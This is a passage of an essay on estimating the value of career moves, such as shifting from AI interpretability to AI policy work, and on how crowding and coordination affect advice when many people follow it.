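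A related mistake is to judge an approach as if it addressed the whole problem. Contract conditions affect only the AI systems that governments buy. If those systems account for 2 percent of the harm AI might do, and preventing all the harm is worth 10,000 units, the importance of contract conditions is at most 200 units.

Interpretability has an upper limit too, because a company can understand a model perfectly and release it anyway. If perfect interpretability would prevent 20 percent of the harm, its importance is at most 2,000 units. With similar tractability, contract conditions would then have a relative importance of 0.1, and Lena's final result would be between 0.07 and 0.36. If she applied a limit only to policy, she would underestimate the value of moving by a factor of five.

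It's also easy to count one consideration twice. Lena might give contract conditions a low importance because officials ignore outside advice, and then halve the result for the same reason. She could also err in the other direction by raising tractability because so much easy work remains in a small area. Under logarithmic returns, dividing by the number of workers already accounts for this, so doubling tractability as well would wrongly raise the result from 3.6 to 7.2. Writing a one-sentence justification beside each input makes double counting easier to notice.

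Averaging ratios can also mislead. Suppose Lena thinks contract work is equally likely to be ten times as important as interpretability or a tenth as important. The average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so contract work seems about five times as important. But if she instead compares interpretability with contract work, the possible ratios are still 0.1 and 10, so interpretability seems about five times as important. She can avoid this contradiction by estimating both in a fixed unit, such as the percentage points by which each reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and comparing the two averages.

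Errors grow when people multiply uncertain numbers. Lena's estimate has five inputs: the head counts, the exponent, the loss from changing fields, the chance of failure and relative importance. Suppose each could throw the answer off by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the typical combined error is a factor of about 12. If they all point the same way, the combined error is a factor of 243. Someone who is tired of their present job may well skew all five guesses in favour of moving.

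One protection is to estimate the answer again with a method that doesn't use crowding. For example, Lena might guess that three years of policy work would give her a 20 percent chance of getting a government to adopt a testing requirement worth 30 units, for an expected 6 units. In the same time she could finish six interpretability projects, each with a one-in-four chance of producing a tool worth 2 units, for an expected 3 units. The ratio is 2, which falls within the range of 0.73 to 3.6. These guesses are no more certain than the first ones, but they are about events she can picture and discuss with people who have done the work. If the two methods had given 2 and 0.04, at least one of them would have contained a serious mistake.

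### When many people take the same advice

Advice that is right for one person can be wrong if 50 people follow it. Suppose the policy area has room for five more people, each of whom would do 3.6 units of good a year there instead of 1 unit in interpretability. If five people move, they do 18 units instead of 5, a gain of 13. If 50 people move, only five of them find anything useful to do. Together the 50 do 18 units instead of 50, a loss of 32, even though each of them may have correctly calculated what one person would achieve by moving alone.

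This result doesn't require a fixed number of places. Under logarithmic returns, the first newcomer does 3.6 units, the second does 3 and the fiftieth does only 0.33. All fifty together do about 45 units, less than the 50 they gave up.

People may keep entering after they notice the crowd. If the area has only five useful places and every newcomer has an equal chance of getting one, moving looks worthwhile until 18 people have moved. The 18 units then average 1 unit per person, and the whole gain from moving has disappeared.

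*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, a forum post, models a similar problem for people who leave other careers to look for AI safety jobs. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her thirties who donates about 10 percent of her income and has six months of savings to live on while she applies. More applicants help employers find better people, but those who fail have given up income and donations for nothing. In one version of the model, about 11,600 applicants would be best for society, but individuals have an incentive to keep entering until there are more than 178,000.

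The gap exists because Alice doesn't bear the full cost of trying. In the example, another applicant benefits society only if they add at least $18,000 a year in expected impact, to make up for the donations lost when an attempt fails. Another attempt costs Alice herself only about $690.

These figures are illustrative and depend on how much applicants differ. A large pool is worth having if a few candidates are far better than the rest, because it's more likely to include one of them, but most additional applicants add little if the best are only slightly better than the others. According to the post, nobody has published the data needed to tell which is true. The post's model assumes that employers can see exactly who is best. MATS's difficulty in predicting which applicants would do well suggests that they can't, so a larger pool is probably worth less than the model implies.

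Alice can reduce the risk by applying for a few jobs before leaving her current one. She could also apply for a career-transition grant and treat a rejection as evidence against moving. According to the post, the problem is less serious for people early in their careers.

Overconfidence makes the rush worse. In a 1999 study by Camerer and Lovallo, as summarised by Innovation Growth Lab, players chose whether to enter a market that rewarded its highest-ranked entrants. The entrants' combined profit averaged $16.87 a round when chance decided the ranking. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill, and together they lost an average of $1.56 a round. People considering a policy career may make the same mistake if each expects to be one of the best advisers.

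Other experiments are more encouraging. Seale and Olson (2001), in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, found that the number of entrants matched the size of the market well, even when players were uncertain how many it could hold. But coordination became difficult when Seale and Olson added legitimation, where early entrants make a new market more credible and so attract others. A new policy area probably works like this, since funders and officials take it more seriously once several people work there. Career changers also get far less practice than players in an experiment, because most choose a field only a few times in their lives.

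### Deciding together, spreading out and sharing counts

The 50 people would do best to decide as a group. 80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach", in which people list the community's best opportunities, work out the ideal way to divide everyone among those opportunities, and then ask how one person can bring the actual division closer to that ideal. If the group could find ten areas like Lena's, with room for five people in each, it would gain 130 units instead of losing 32.

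Few groups know that much about their options or their members, but a career adviser or a funder could help allocate people by no longer recommending an area once five people have accepted posts there. Everyone would then depend on one judgement, and if the adviser overestimated how much the area could achieve, all five would make the same mistake. 80,000 Hours is unsure how centralised such decisions should be, since a few decision-makers can coordinate more easily but have less varied opinions.

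People who can't talk to one another can still spread out. Suppose each of the 50 rolls a ten-sided die and moves only on a 1. On average five people move, but sometimes more do, and sometimes fewer do and places stay empty, so an average of about 4.2 of the five places are filled. The expected gain is 4.2 × 3.6 − 5, or about 10 units, which is most of the 13 from perfect coordination. But the rule works only if people know roughly how many others got the same advice. With 200 people instead of 50, about 20 would move, and the group would lose about 2 units.

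Differences in skill and taste can spread people across careers much as choosing at random would. 80,000 Hours suggests that even if everyone agreed on priorities, a community should put only about 40 percent of its people into the most effective area. About 23 percent would work in the next one or two areas, 12 percent would research priorities, 15 percent would spread out over neglected areas that might become important, and 10 percent would work where success is likely. It says any of these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points, and they assume that all the areas can absorb similar numbers of people.

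One reason to send a few people to neglected areas is that everyone else can learn from what they find. In the pessimistic version of Lena's estimate, moving is worth 1.45 units if the area is workable and nothing if it isn't. The average is 0.73, so nobody should move permanently. But if Lena went for a year and told the others whether the area was workable, the expected loss from the trial would be about 0.27 units. There is a 50% chance that she and four others could then work there and gain about 2.3 units a year between them. The expected gain is therefore about 1.1 units a year, which would make up for the loss within months. This assumes that a year is long enough to find out and that she could return to interpretability without losing much.

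Public counts require the least agreement, since anyone can look up how many people work in an area and still decide alone. They also help advisers and funders divide people between areas. But a count of current workers changes too late to prevent a rush. If 50 people see that an area has five specialists and all spend two years training for it, the count will still be five when the last of them starts training. Once it reaches 55, the next group may all avoid the area, even if many of the 55 are about to leave.

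A better list would include people who are training for an area or have accepted a job there, and estimate how many more people the area could use. A job board, such as the one 80,000 Hours set up in 2017, shows which jobs are open but usually not how many people are preparing to apply for them. Advisers could help by publishing how many people they encouraged to enter each area in the past year and how many found work there. Stated plans are less reliable, because people often change their minds and some might announce a plan early to keep competitors away.
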